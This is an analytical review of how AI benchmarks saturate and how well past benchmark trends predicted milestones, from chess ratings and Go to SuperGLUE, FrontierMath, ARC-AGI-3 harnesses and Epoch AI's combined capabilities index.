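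According to the study's abstract, expert curation does help benchmarks resist saturation. Benchmarks whose questions came from experts had lower indices than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The body of the paper claims only that expert design may help, since the crowdsourced benchmarks were older overall. There are also clear exceptions. Math-500, which the study classes as expert-curated, has an index of 0.92. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is in the same category, and the five scores listed for it give an index of about 0.8.

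Experts may write questions with fewer shortcuts, or they may only write harder ones, which would delay saturation without making the test a better measure of the ability. Akhtar and colleagues found documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were more often saturated, but they were about 21 months older on average, so researchers have had longer to look for faults in them.

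### Writing tests that level off below the maximum

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the index to seven writing benchmarks and proposes that some tasks have a ceiling no model can exceed. The paper defines this ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt resolves. An arithmetic question fully determines its answer, so its ceiling is 1. A request for a short story has a lower ceiling because it leaves much unspecified, including the reader's taste.

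All but one of the writing benchmarks had high saturation, and most had top scores well below the maximum. The best scores on the highly saturated mathematics benchmarks were nearly perfect. Among tests of factual questions, scores were high and still fairly spread out on SimpleQA, but models' scores were clustered well below 100% on Natural Questions and QuAC, which have more ambiguous questions. Majumdar takes this pattern as a sign that writing and ambiguous questions depend on information the model does not have.

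The theory predicts this pattern, but the index is weak evidence for the theory. The index is the same whether a group of models is stuck at 70% because of a permanent limit or only until the next improvement in training.

The formula also suits writing scores poorly. Akhtar and colleagues use a standard error that assumes each answer is right or wrong, and they warn that scores from judges need a different estimate. A story usually receives a rating, and ratings of different stories tend to vary much less than a mixture of zeros and ones with the same average. If two models average 80 and 76 out of 100 on 100 writing prompts, the standard formula gives an index of 0.95. If each model's ratings typically vary by 10 points from story to story, using the correct variance lowers the index to 0.45. The method of calculation may therefore explain part of the high saturation of writing tests.

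A better test of Majumdar's explanation would be to give models the missing information, such as a description of the reader's preferences, and see whether the scores rise. If the explanation is right, they should rise to the extent that this information can be supplied.

### Forty-one models on one narrow task

Intent classification is a narrow task in which a program labels a user's request with one of a fixed list of purposes. For example, "Set an alarm for 7am" should be labeled "alarm_set". In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 small language models on eight datasets of this kind. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters and received the list of labels but no worked examples.

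One study used a different definition, counting a benchmark as saturated if more than half of the models score above 80%. SNIPS, which has only seven possible intents, met this definition because 32 of the 41 models passed 80%. One of them, BLOOM-7B, scored 91.4% on SNIPS but only 20.8% on the study's combined measure for all eight datasets. A high score on SNIPS is therefore very weak evidence of how a model will do on other requests.

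On six of the other datasets, no model reached 80%. The hardest was Powerplay11, a set of real customer messages to a fantasy cricket company, sorted into 53 intents, on which the best model scored 53.7%. Scores varied most on messages to two online shops, one selling health supplements and the other mattresses. Like SNIPS, these benchmarks are narrow, but they still separate good small models from bad ones. How soon a narrow benchmark saturates seems to depend partly on how many answers it allows and how easily they can be confused.

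The definition by Ganesh and colleagues and the saturation index by Akhtar and colleagues can give different results for the same test. On MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant, the best model scored 71.8% and the average was 43.2%, so the test is far from saturated by the 80% rule. But MASSIVE has high saturation by the index. Ganesh and colleagues compared the top five models in pairs and found no significant difference in any of the ten comparisons. With 500 questions, the fifth model would have to trail the best by about eight points to bring the index below 0.7, and a gap that large would have been significant.

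The 41 models' scores on MASSIVE are widely spread overall but close together at the top. A company can therefore use the test to rule out most of the models, but not to pick the best of the top five. For a history of progress, the overall spread matters more than the small gaps at the top.

The labels may also keep the leading models from scoring much higher. For 21 of the 41 models, the most common mistake on MASSIVE was confusing a request to play music with a question about music. Ganesh and colleagues think overlap between the two labels is probably the cause, because models from many developers made the same mistake.

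The 80% threshold is arbitrary, and it is easier to reach on a dataset with seven possible answers than on one with 150. The study also left out the largest models, so a dataset that is hard for these 41 models may be easy for state-of-the-art ones. Most scores come from the first 500 items of each dataset, which may not be typical of the rest. One model scored zero on MASSIVE because it used up its limit of 20 tokens (word fragments) on reasoning before answering.

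## When benchmark trends predicted a milestone and when they did not

Chess programs earn ratings by winning games, as human players do, on a scale with no fixed maximum. Before 1997, several people plotted the ratings of the best programs, extended the line to the world champion's rating, and predicted to within a few years when a machine would beat him. Forecasts for the board game Go, and for several tests of language and mathematics, were much less accurate.

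### How chess ratings work

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess uses. It converts the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score per game, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

In October 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, won both games he played in New York against Deep Thought, a chess machine rated about 350 points below him. For Kasparov the exponent is −350/400 = −0.875, and 10^−0.875 is about 0.13. His expected score was therefore 1/1.13, or 0.88 per game, for a total of 1.76 over the two games.

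Each result then changes the ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K controls how fast ratings change. If K is 10, a win in one of those games would have raised Kasparov's rating by 1.2 points, and a loss would have lowered it by 8.8. If a player keeps doing better than expected, their rating rises until the expected scores match the results.

A given rating gap means the same expected score anywhere on the scale. A program that gains 50 points in a year should score about 57% against its predecessor, whether it started at 1,500 or 3,000. But a program that already scores 97% on a percentage test can't gain another five points.

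AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates beginners at about 800 and gives the highest human rating ever as 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558. If his rating and the program's are comparable, Carlsen at his peak could expect to score about two points in a hundred games against it. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technological progress, knows of no particular upper limit on chess ratings, so they could keep measuring progress long after programs had passed every human player.

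### A trend line that pointed to 1997

The best-known chess forecast, described in a footnote by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best programs from 1965 onward, and the extended line passed Kasparov's rating in 1997. Deep Blue beat him in a six-game match in May of that year. The footnote was written 25 years after the textbook and gives no page reference, slope or margin of error, so it is weak evidence of how firmly Russell and Norvig committed to a single year.

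Other data do support a date around then. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that the best chess programs were rated about 2,000 points in 1980 and gained an average of about 50 points a year over four decades. Kasparov's rating in the mid-1990s was around 2,800, which programs improving at that rate would have reached in 1996.

A slightly different slope changes the predicted date. L. Stephen Coles, whose history of computer chess is available from the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, calculated in 1994 that ratings had risen by roughly 40 points a year since 1960. At that rate, the same program would not reach the milestone until 2000. An error of 100 points in the starting rating also shifts the date by two years or more. The trend therefore supported a forecast of somewhere between the mid-1990s and the early 2000s, and predicting the exact year took some luck.

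The textbook also appeared only two years before the match, when the best machines were already close to the champion. Ray Kurzweil forecast further ahead. By his own later account, he noted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that computers were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating hardly moved, which implied that computers would overtake the best human in 1998. Coles's graph also seems to extend past the date it was made. AI Impacts points out that "now" on the graph is around 1993, so the later part must have been imagined, and finds that part approximately correct.

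All three forecasts extended the same history of chess ratings, so they are not independent successes. If ratings had unexpectedly departed from that trend in 1994, all three would have failed.

### Forecasts made without a trend

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It took 30 years longer than that. One estimate gives the first complete chess program, from about the same year as the prediction, a rating of 800. To meet Simon's deadline, programs would have had to gain about 190 points a year, roughly four times their actual rate. Simon had no series of ratings to check his prediction against.

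Sceptical forecasts were sometimes more accurate. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978. Beating a strong master is easier than beating the champion, so the researchers were even further off than their loss suggests.

By about 1990, specialists had noticed that computers were close to beating the world chess champion. The preface to a book of that time, reproduced in *ComputerChess History*, describes the champion's defeat as "in sight". In the early 1980s only the best computers had played at master level, but by then machines sold in ordinary shops did, and the best ones occasionally beat top grandmasters. The prediction was right but gave no date, so nobody can calculate how many years it was off.

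A list of chess forecasts is still a biased sample, because people remember the striking hits and misses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the textbook's forecast an exception and cite work from 2015 that found most earlier AI forecasts ineffective. They suggest that a specific target helped. Most other forecasters were trying to predict when machine intelligence in general would arrive, for which no metric exists.

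### Why chess progress was so steady

Chess programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations, and faster computers let them search further ahead. According to Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), machines reached champion level in large part because the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 23 doublings in 40 years, or one every 21 months.

Grace recounts that in the 1970s Ken Thompson measured how much extra search improved play by having versions of his chess program Belle play each other. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each additional level of search added around 200 points. Levy and Monroe Newborn later estimated that one more level required a computer six times as fast. Since computers kept getting faster by a roughly constant factor each year, ratings could rise by a roughly constant amount.

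This arithmetic comes surprisingly close to Deep Blue's actual speed. Deep Thought examined about 700,000 positions a second when it lost to Kasparov in 1989. It was rated 350 points below him, and he may have played another 200 points better because he had studied its games. Closing a gap of 550 points would take about three more levels, which would require a computer 216 times as fast (6 × 6 × 6). That computer would examine about 150 million positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue.

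The fit is better than it should be, because Thompson and Newborn both found that each extra level of search added less above a rating of 2,000. Speed alone would probably have left Deep Blue short, so better programming must have supplied some of the gain. Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of all progress in chess, but calls the estimates very noisy.

The LessWrong post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a similar split from a later experiment, which compared versions of the chess program Stockfish. A desktop computer from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as a similarly priced one from 2013. With eight times the computing power, the 2013 version gained 189 points, closing 30% to 50% of its gap with the newer versions, depending on how the author measured the gap. Better algorithms explain the rest. The 2013 version needed about 32 times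 the computing power to match the newer program.

The series had one large irregularity in 2008, when ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association rose at once by about four years' worth of normal progress, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. srconstantin (2017), in *performance trends in ai*, links this to a jump in hardware. The association had moved to computers with faster processors and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But Grace notes that a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, and that two other rating lists jumped then without changing their hardware. So better software and better hardware both contributed.

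If the contest with Kasparov had fallen near such a jump, a good extrapolation could have been off by about four years. The early ratings are also unreliable. AI Impacts could find no source for Moravec's rating of 800 for a program in 1957, and Coles's graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 around 1950. Errors of this size affect a line fitted over several decades less than one that starts in the 1950s and has few later points.

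### Winning a match before having the higher rating

Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but according to AI Impacts, the highest machine rating did not pass the highest human rating until 2006. That year the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2,902 on the Swedish list, while Kasparov's highest rating was 2,851. Whether a forecast was right therefore depends on whether it predicted a match win or a higher rating.

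Part of the nine-year difference arose because Deep Blue ran on special chips that IBM built for chess, while the Swedish association tested programs on ordinary computers. Ratings on the association's list rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by 50 points a year. Counting back from Rybka's rating at this rate gives about 2,450 for the best program on an ordinary computer in 1997. Moravec puts Deep Blue above 2,700. By this rough calculation, IBM's hardware and engineering put it some five years ahead of those programs.

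The match was also too short to settle who was stronger. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, for a score of 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. The standard error of that percentage is about 15 points, so Deep Blue could still have been the weaker player. Kasparov had won their first match, in February 1996. A machine can beat the champion before it is reliably better, and such a match also requires a company to pay for the machine and a champion to agree to play.

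Even a perfect forecast of a score does not tell us which events will follow from it. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* accepts that people often succeed in extending a steady line by a year or two. But they usually want to know which height on the graph corresponds to an important change in the world. This was known for chess, because the champion had a rating before any machine came near it, but for most abilities nobody has a comparable number in advance.

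Moravec estimated that Deep Blue had about 3% of the processing power of a human brain. After it beat Kasparov, he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with about 3% efficiency, and he took the result as support for his general method of comparing computers with brains. But he could have chosen a different efficiency if Deep Blue had needed 1% or 10% of a brain's processing power to win. The victory therefore did little to test his method, which he also used to predict when computers would match human abilities in general.

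### Go before AlphaGo

Go had most of what made chess predictable. Programs and people could play each other, and both had ranks. Kyu ranks, for less experienced players, count down to 1, and dan ranks, for stronger players, count up. The weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, about one for each rank of difference.

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In a contest that ran until 2000, programs won prizes for beating strong young players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and didn't change over another three years. The data improved once programs began to play people regularly on an internet server. Zen19, one of the best programs, gained close to one dan a year from 2009.

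In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and might beat the human champion in about a decade if this continued. The same year, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, also guessed ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, about eight years earlier than both had forecast.

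AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained to suggest moves and judge positions. Other programs had already begun to use such networks. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* argues that including this earlier work would make AlphaGo's jump look slightly smaller but not remove it. The size of the jump also depends on hardware, because AlphaGo's rating varied when DeepMind tested it on one machine and across many.

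The amount of effort going into Go had also changed. In 2013, according to Grace, most Go programs came from individuals, pairs of programmers or university groups. Their progress was a poor guide to what a large company could do with a new method and far more computing power. IBM had also put corporate money into chess, but its project had been running since 1989, and its machines were already part of the record when the textbook came out.

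The usual explanations for why extrapolation worked in chess are its open-ended scale, rated human players and decades of results. Go had all three, and extrapolation still failed badly.

### Speech transcription and protein structure

Speech recognition has a long record because the American standards agency NIST ran public evaluations of it. Grace reproduces the results for various transcription tasks. Her report also includes plots of word error rate against the quantity of training data, with lines extended until the errors reach zero. These plots predict how much data a method would need to reach a given error rate, but predicting when it will get there also requires a forecast of how fast the data will grow and an assumption that nobody will find a better method.

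A better method arrived in 2011, when a Microsoft team reported that a deep neural network had cut the error rate on one set of recorded telephone conversations, from the Switchboard collection, from 23.6% to 16.1%. In October 2016 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard, the same as it had measured for professional transcribers. IBM then measured transcribers itself and in March 2017 published a human error rate of 5.1%, compared with 5.5% for its own system. Whether machines had matched people by then depended on which company's human baseline was used.

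There is no well-known dated forecast of this milestone to check. A forecaster would have had to predict both the machines' scores and a human baseline that two companies could not agree on. When word error rates are between 5% and 6%, a difference of less than a percentage point in the human baseline can move the milestone's date by a year or more.

Protein-structure prediction offers a cleaner test. In the CASP contest, held every two years since 1994, teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the teams cannot have seen the answers. The main score rates how closely a predicted structure fits the measured one, from 0 to 100. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, informally treats about 90 as comparable with laboratory results.

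In the hardest category, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016 and nearly 60 in 2018, when DeepMind first entered with AlphaFold. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87 in that category and 92.4 across all categories. The results up to 2016 gave little reason to expect 90 soon. A forecast that assumed another gain like 2018's, of almost 20 points, would have predicted a little under 80 for the hardest category in 2020, which was still too low but much closer.

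This calculation was made afterwards, and no widely cited forecast used it. Two points are also too few to fit a line reliably, especially since each contest uses new proteins, which are harder in some years. But the example shows that one result from a new method can be more useful for forecasting than a decade of results from older ones.

The score also had a meaning outside the contest because it compared predicted structures with laboratory measurements. But when the milestone was reached depends on how it is defined. AlphaFold passed 90 in 2020 for proteins overall but not in the hardest category, and a predicted structure that closely matches the measured one does not show how the protein moves or binds to a drug.

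### Forecasts of language and reasoning scores

Reviews of past progress gave little warning of the fast progress in language processing that followed. In 2013 Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in several areas of machine learning. AI Impacts later noted that progress in machine learning had generally been faster by 2017. But in January 2017 srconstantin found that deep learning was generally doing no better than the existing trend in language processing. GPT and BERT appeared in 2018, and within about a year a model had passed the human average on GLUE.

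The first of these findings depends partly on the choice of scale. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, the gains shrink from ten points to five, but the number of errors halves each time. Grace herself warns that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other, and that one more percentage point of accuracy may add more to the usefulness of translation software at 90% than at 30%.

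Barnett (2020) posted a question about SuperGLUE, *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*, on Metaculus, a website where people submit and update predictions. The question was open from 6 August to 1 November 2020, and the combined forecast of its 37 forecasters was 11 March 2021. Metaculus set the result at 30 December 2020, when DeBERTa had just passed the human average.

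On the closing date, forecasters expected to wait another 130 days, more than twice the 59 it took. The 71-day error is much smaller than the eight-year error for Go, but the task was also much easier than predicting an event a decade away. Google's T5 had already come within half a point of the human score, and forecasters only had to judge when someone would gain the rest.

The event was also only a change on a leaderboard, so forecasters could have predicted its exact date without predicting any change in how well machines understand English.

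In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated from the published results of GPT-3 and its smaller versions on many language tests to estimate how scores would rise with more computing power. He concluded that getting close to the best possible performance would take at least about a thousand times more training computation than GPT-3 had used. Later that month, DeBERTa passed the human average on SuperGLUE with fewer than a hundredth of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

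This does not refute his curves, because they described prompted models and Microsoft had fine-tuned DeBERTa for each task. But anyone who used the curves to predict a date for SuperGLUE would have been wrong. They predicted scores at a given amount of computation, and the date also depends on budgets, computer prices and other methods that might reach the same score with less computation.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts from a prize contest in which forecasters predicted what the best scores on several benchmarks would be in June 2022. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, and the MMLU exam. The table below compares the forecasts for these two tests with a more recent forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming competition problems.

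| Test | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | 33% | 19 points too low |

The best published MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began and had not changed by the last week of June 2022, so the forecast of 12.7% looked too optimistic. Just before the deadline, Google published results for Minerva, a language model it had trained further on mathematical text. Minerva wrote out many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The forecasters had also predicted a score of about 52% for 2025, so their main error was expecting the rise to take four years when it took less than one.

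Forecasts on the other questions in Steinhardt's contest were not consistently too cautious. On a test of recognising actions in videos, the best system scored 75.3%, above the forecast of 73.0%. On a test of whether image classifiers could resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures, the best classifier scored 66.6%, below the forecast of 70.4%.

The LiveCodeBench Pro figures come from a 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute adds a caveat about the problem sets, so the 19-point difference is not an exact measure of the forecasting error. If the problems behind the result were easier or harder than the ones forecasters had in mind, that would explain part of the difference. This affects Elo ratings less because they adjust for the strength of each opponent.

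### Which features separate the cases

The table compares the conditions under which people made, or could have made, each forecast.

| Case | Top of the scale | People on the scale | Results before the forecast | Main change in methods or effort | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | No known limit | Yes | About 30 years | Gradual | Correct year, made two years ahead |
| Go, 2016 | No practical limit | Yes | About 30 years, poor at first | Neural networks and a large company | About eight years late |
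| Speech, 2016 | No errors | Yes, but disputed | Decades | Neural networks | None well known |
| Protein structure, 2020 | 100 | No, compared with laboratory results | 12 contests by 2016 | DeepMind's entry | None widely cited |
| SuperGLUE, 2020 | At most 100 | Yes, but uncertain | Under two years | Larger and better pretrained models | 71 days late, made months ahead |
| MATH, 2022 | At most 100% | Not needed for the forecast | Under one year | More mathematical training and repeated answers | Far too low, made ten months ahead |

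A scale with no maximum score can keep measuring progress, but that progress may still be irregular, as it was in Go. A maximum matters less when the target is far below it. MATH scores had plenty of room to rise above 12.7%, so the benchmark's ceiling did not cause the forecasting error.

Human ratings link a score to the event being forecast, so forecasters can name the target in advance. They helped equally in chess and Go, so they cannot explain why the forecast succeeded for one game and failed for the other. SuperGLUE's human baseline provided a much weaker link, because it was too uncertain to show whether a half-point lead over it was real.

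A long series of results is of limited use to a forecaster. It shows how much the rate of progress has varied, which helps the forecaster choose a realistic range. In chess, it would have shown whether a gain of 40 or 50 points a year was typical. But 30 years of Go results could not have shown how strong a program would become with a method that nobody had fully developed.

The idea that trends continue while inputs stay steady best fits the contrast between chess and Go. In chess, search remained the main method while computers kept getting faster and programmers gradually improved their programs. In Go, speech and protein structure, a new method raised performance within a few years by more than the earlier trend suggested. This comparison is flawed because people usually decide that the inputs have changed after they see the scores jump, so "steady inputs" can end up merely describing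 a trend that happened to continue. To test the explanation fairly, forecasters would have to record signs of change beforehand, such as a large company hiring a team or a new method winning its first contest.

The forecasts are also hard to compare because Russell and Norvig looked two years ahead and Bostrom looked ten. If Bostrom had written in late 2015 and known that AlphaGo had secretly beaten the European champion Fan Hui, his forecast would have been much closer. Kurzweil's chess forecast is better evidence that the trend itself was useful, because he made it many years before the match, but it is only one case.

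The size of the error also depends on whether the forecaster predicts a score or a date. When scores are rising, predicting too low a score can be the same mistake as predicting too late a date. The MATH forecasters underestimated the 2022 score by almost 38 points, but their forecast of 52% for 2025 was about three years late. Anyone who compares forecasts across benchmarks has to choose one kind of error, and a three-year error would be good for Go but terrible for SuperGLUE.

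## Harder tests and combined scales since SuperGLUE

Since SuperGLUE, some researchers have tried to make benchmarks last longer by writing harder questions, or by adding new ones as models learn to answer the old ones. Others accept that models will eventually score near the top of any single test, so they combine many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that single tests usually saturate in one to three years, which is still about how long GLUE and SuperGLUE lasted.

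### Harder questions

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site QbitAI. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch AI corrected the problem set between those dates, so the scores below come from two versions of the test.

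| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Corrected | 73.2% | 30 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Corrected | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

The first two scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The other three are OpenAI's figures, which the software company Vellum reproduces. The counts out of 41 are an inference. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the corrected tier has 43 problems, but two are public and do not count towards the main score.

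Part of the rise came from the correction. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40% for the original Tier 4, so a perfect model could reliably score only about 60%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was more than three-fifths of that. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for its score, because the model solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to but 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back.

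OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates" Tier 4. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation also requires the leading models to be statistically indistinguishable, and they probably are. Astra solved four more problems than Fable 5.1. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5.1 did, a difference this clear would occur by chance about one time in eight between two equally good models. Tier 4 started with far more headroom than SuperGLUE, yet models used it up in 14 months.

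Humanity's Last Exam, the set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has been harder to saturate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model scored 74.2% with tools such as web search. In the same comparison, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists 67.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Sampling error on a test this size is about one point, so the exam still separates leading models. However, these are Anthropic's own figures, and differences in the tools or their settings could affect the scores by more than sampling error does.

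### Questions that fool the current model

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that would get harder as models improved. People write questions on a website, trying to make a model fail as it answers them live. Other people check that the model was wrong, and the confirmed failures become test items. When a stronger model becomes available, it replaces the old one and the writers start again.

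The loop takes more work as models improve. Kiela and colleagues cite an earlier project, Adversarial NLI, in which crowdworkers' confirmed success rate fell below one in ten attempts in the later rounds. In "Beat the AI", a reading-comprehension project, writers needed more time to produce each valid item when the model was stronger. People also did worse on the resulting questions, so some of the added difficulty was not specific to models.

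Items collected this way also rank models unfairly. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of ordinary questions wrong, mostly different ones. A test made only of questions that A got wrong gives A a score of zero and B a high score, although the two are equally good. A later round built from B's errors would reverse the result. Comparing all models on the items from one round would still put the model used to collect those items at a disadvantage.

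Dynabench soon hosted ordinary leaderboards as well. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a system that let other research groups set up their own tasks on the platform. A group from Facebook AI and the University of Maryland began collecting quiz questions with a model in the loop. The owners of another task used the leaderboard and automatic scoring but had not yet collected data there. Researchers also tried giving question writers a second model as an assistant, and prompted crowdworkers to write more natural and varied questions.

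Adversarial NLI became a fixed benchmark, and Epoch AI now uses developers' published scores on it, alongside scores on SuperGLUE. Its items were new and difficult when people wrote them, but like any fixed test, it can saturate or leak into training data. Regular updates do not guarantee a clear ranking either, since LiveBench is updated regularly and the scores at the top of its leaderboard were still close together.

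### The same model under two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and they score higher for using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game.

A language model needs a program, called a harness, to show it the game and carry out its moves. The harness also controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. In the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action.

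OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other summarises older material so that a long game still fits in the model's memory. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

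By September 2026 ARC Prize was testing models with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which includes the two features OpenAI had asked for. The two scores also come from different settings for how much Astra reasons before it answers.

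| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning set to maximum, Astra's scores on the two harnesses differed by 36 points. Across reasoning settings, its scores ranged over 45 points with the Standard harness but only about three with the other. Astra could evidently solve nearly all the games even with reasoning set to "none", so its low Standard scores probably reflect trouble keeping track of a game more than trouble understanding it.

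TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains how the two results got mixed up. Many news stories, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gain of 92 points, but the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the gain was 55 points. The other 37 points came from changing Astra's harness and reasoning setting.

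ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it uses that harness to compare companies. The Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with the memory features it was built to use, and it was cheaper to run at every setting. Neither score is definitive, and ARC Prize now publishes both with labels. Readers tracking progress can then see how much of a rise comes from the harness, if both results exist for the same model.

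Comparisons with people also depend on the set-up. Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels when it ran with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning. In another harness, Astra could write and run code, which it used to build maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize warns against comparing those results directly with those of its human players, who had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

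### How overlapping tests form one scale

Elo ratings make it possible to compare chess players who have never met, because they have opponents in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied a similar idea to AI models. Each benchmark takes the place of an opponent and has a difficulty on the same scale as the models' ability:

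expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point, and it depends on the mix of questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, a small increase in ability takes a model from answering most of them wrong to answering most of them right.

This S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, also shows why a test loses its sensitivity before it reaches 100%. If s is the current score, a small gain in ability changes it as follows:

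change in score ≈ slope × s × (1 − s) × gain in ability

At a score of 50%, s × (1 − s) is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, so the same small gain in ability raises the score about a fifth as much. A researcher who looks only at the scores would think progress had slowed by a factor of five.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated scale based on this method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, the first version of the puzzle benchmark, and about 35 on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by the equivalent of roughly 13 to 16 index points a year. At that rate, they would go from 20% to 80% in about a year on ARC-AGI and in two to three years on WeirdML. A benchmark with questions of widely varying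 difficulty should therefore last longer than an equally hard one with questions of similar difficulty.

Combining overlapping tests produces a scale that covers a wider range than any single test. Suppose three tests all have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 90% on the easy test and 20% on the middle one, and a new model scores 80% on the middle test and 10% on the hard one. By the formula, the old model is 14 points below the middle test's difficulty and the new model is 14 points above it, so they are 28 points apart. The old model is also 22 points above the easy test, and the new model is 22 points below the hard one. The hard test is therefore 72 points harder than the easy one, although neither model took both tests.

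Real data are much less tidy, so a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They didn't include release dates or computing power in the formula, yet the estimated ability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time. Epoch AI's current version covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to them.

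Epoch AI compares the index to Elo ratings because neither has a maximum. But the tests behind the index can become too easy to measure stronger models accurately. Chess programs face stronger opponents as they improve, whereas a fixed test doesn't get harder. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, the formula puts models that score 98% and 99% more than three index points apart, while a difference of one percentage point around 50% equals only a fifth of an index point. Small errors in nearly perfect scores can therefore produce large errors in estimated ability.

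Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores in that range are more informative. It also adjusts for known errors in answer keys. Most models score near zero on the newest tests, so those scores are less informative, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those tests are.

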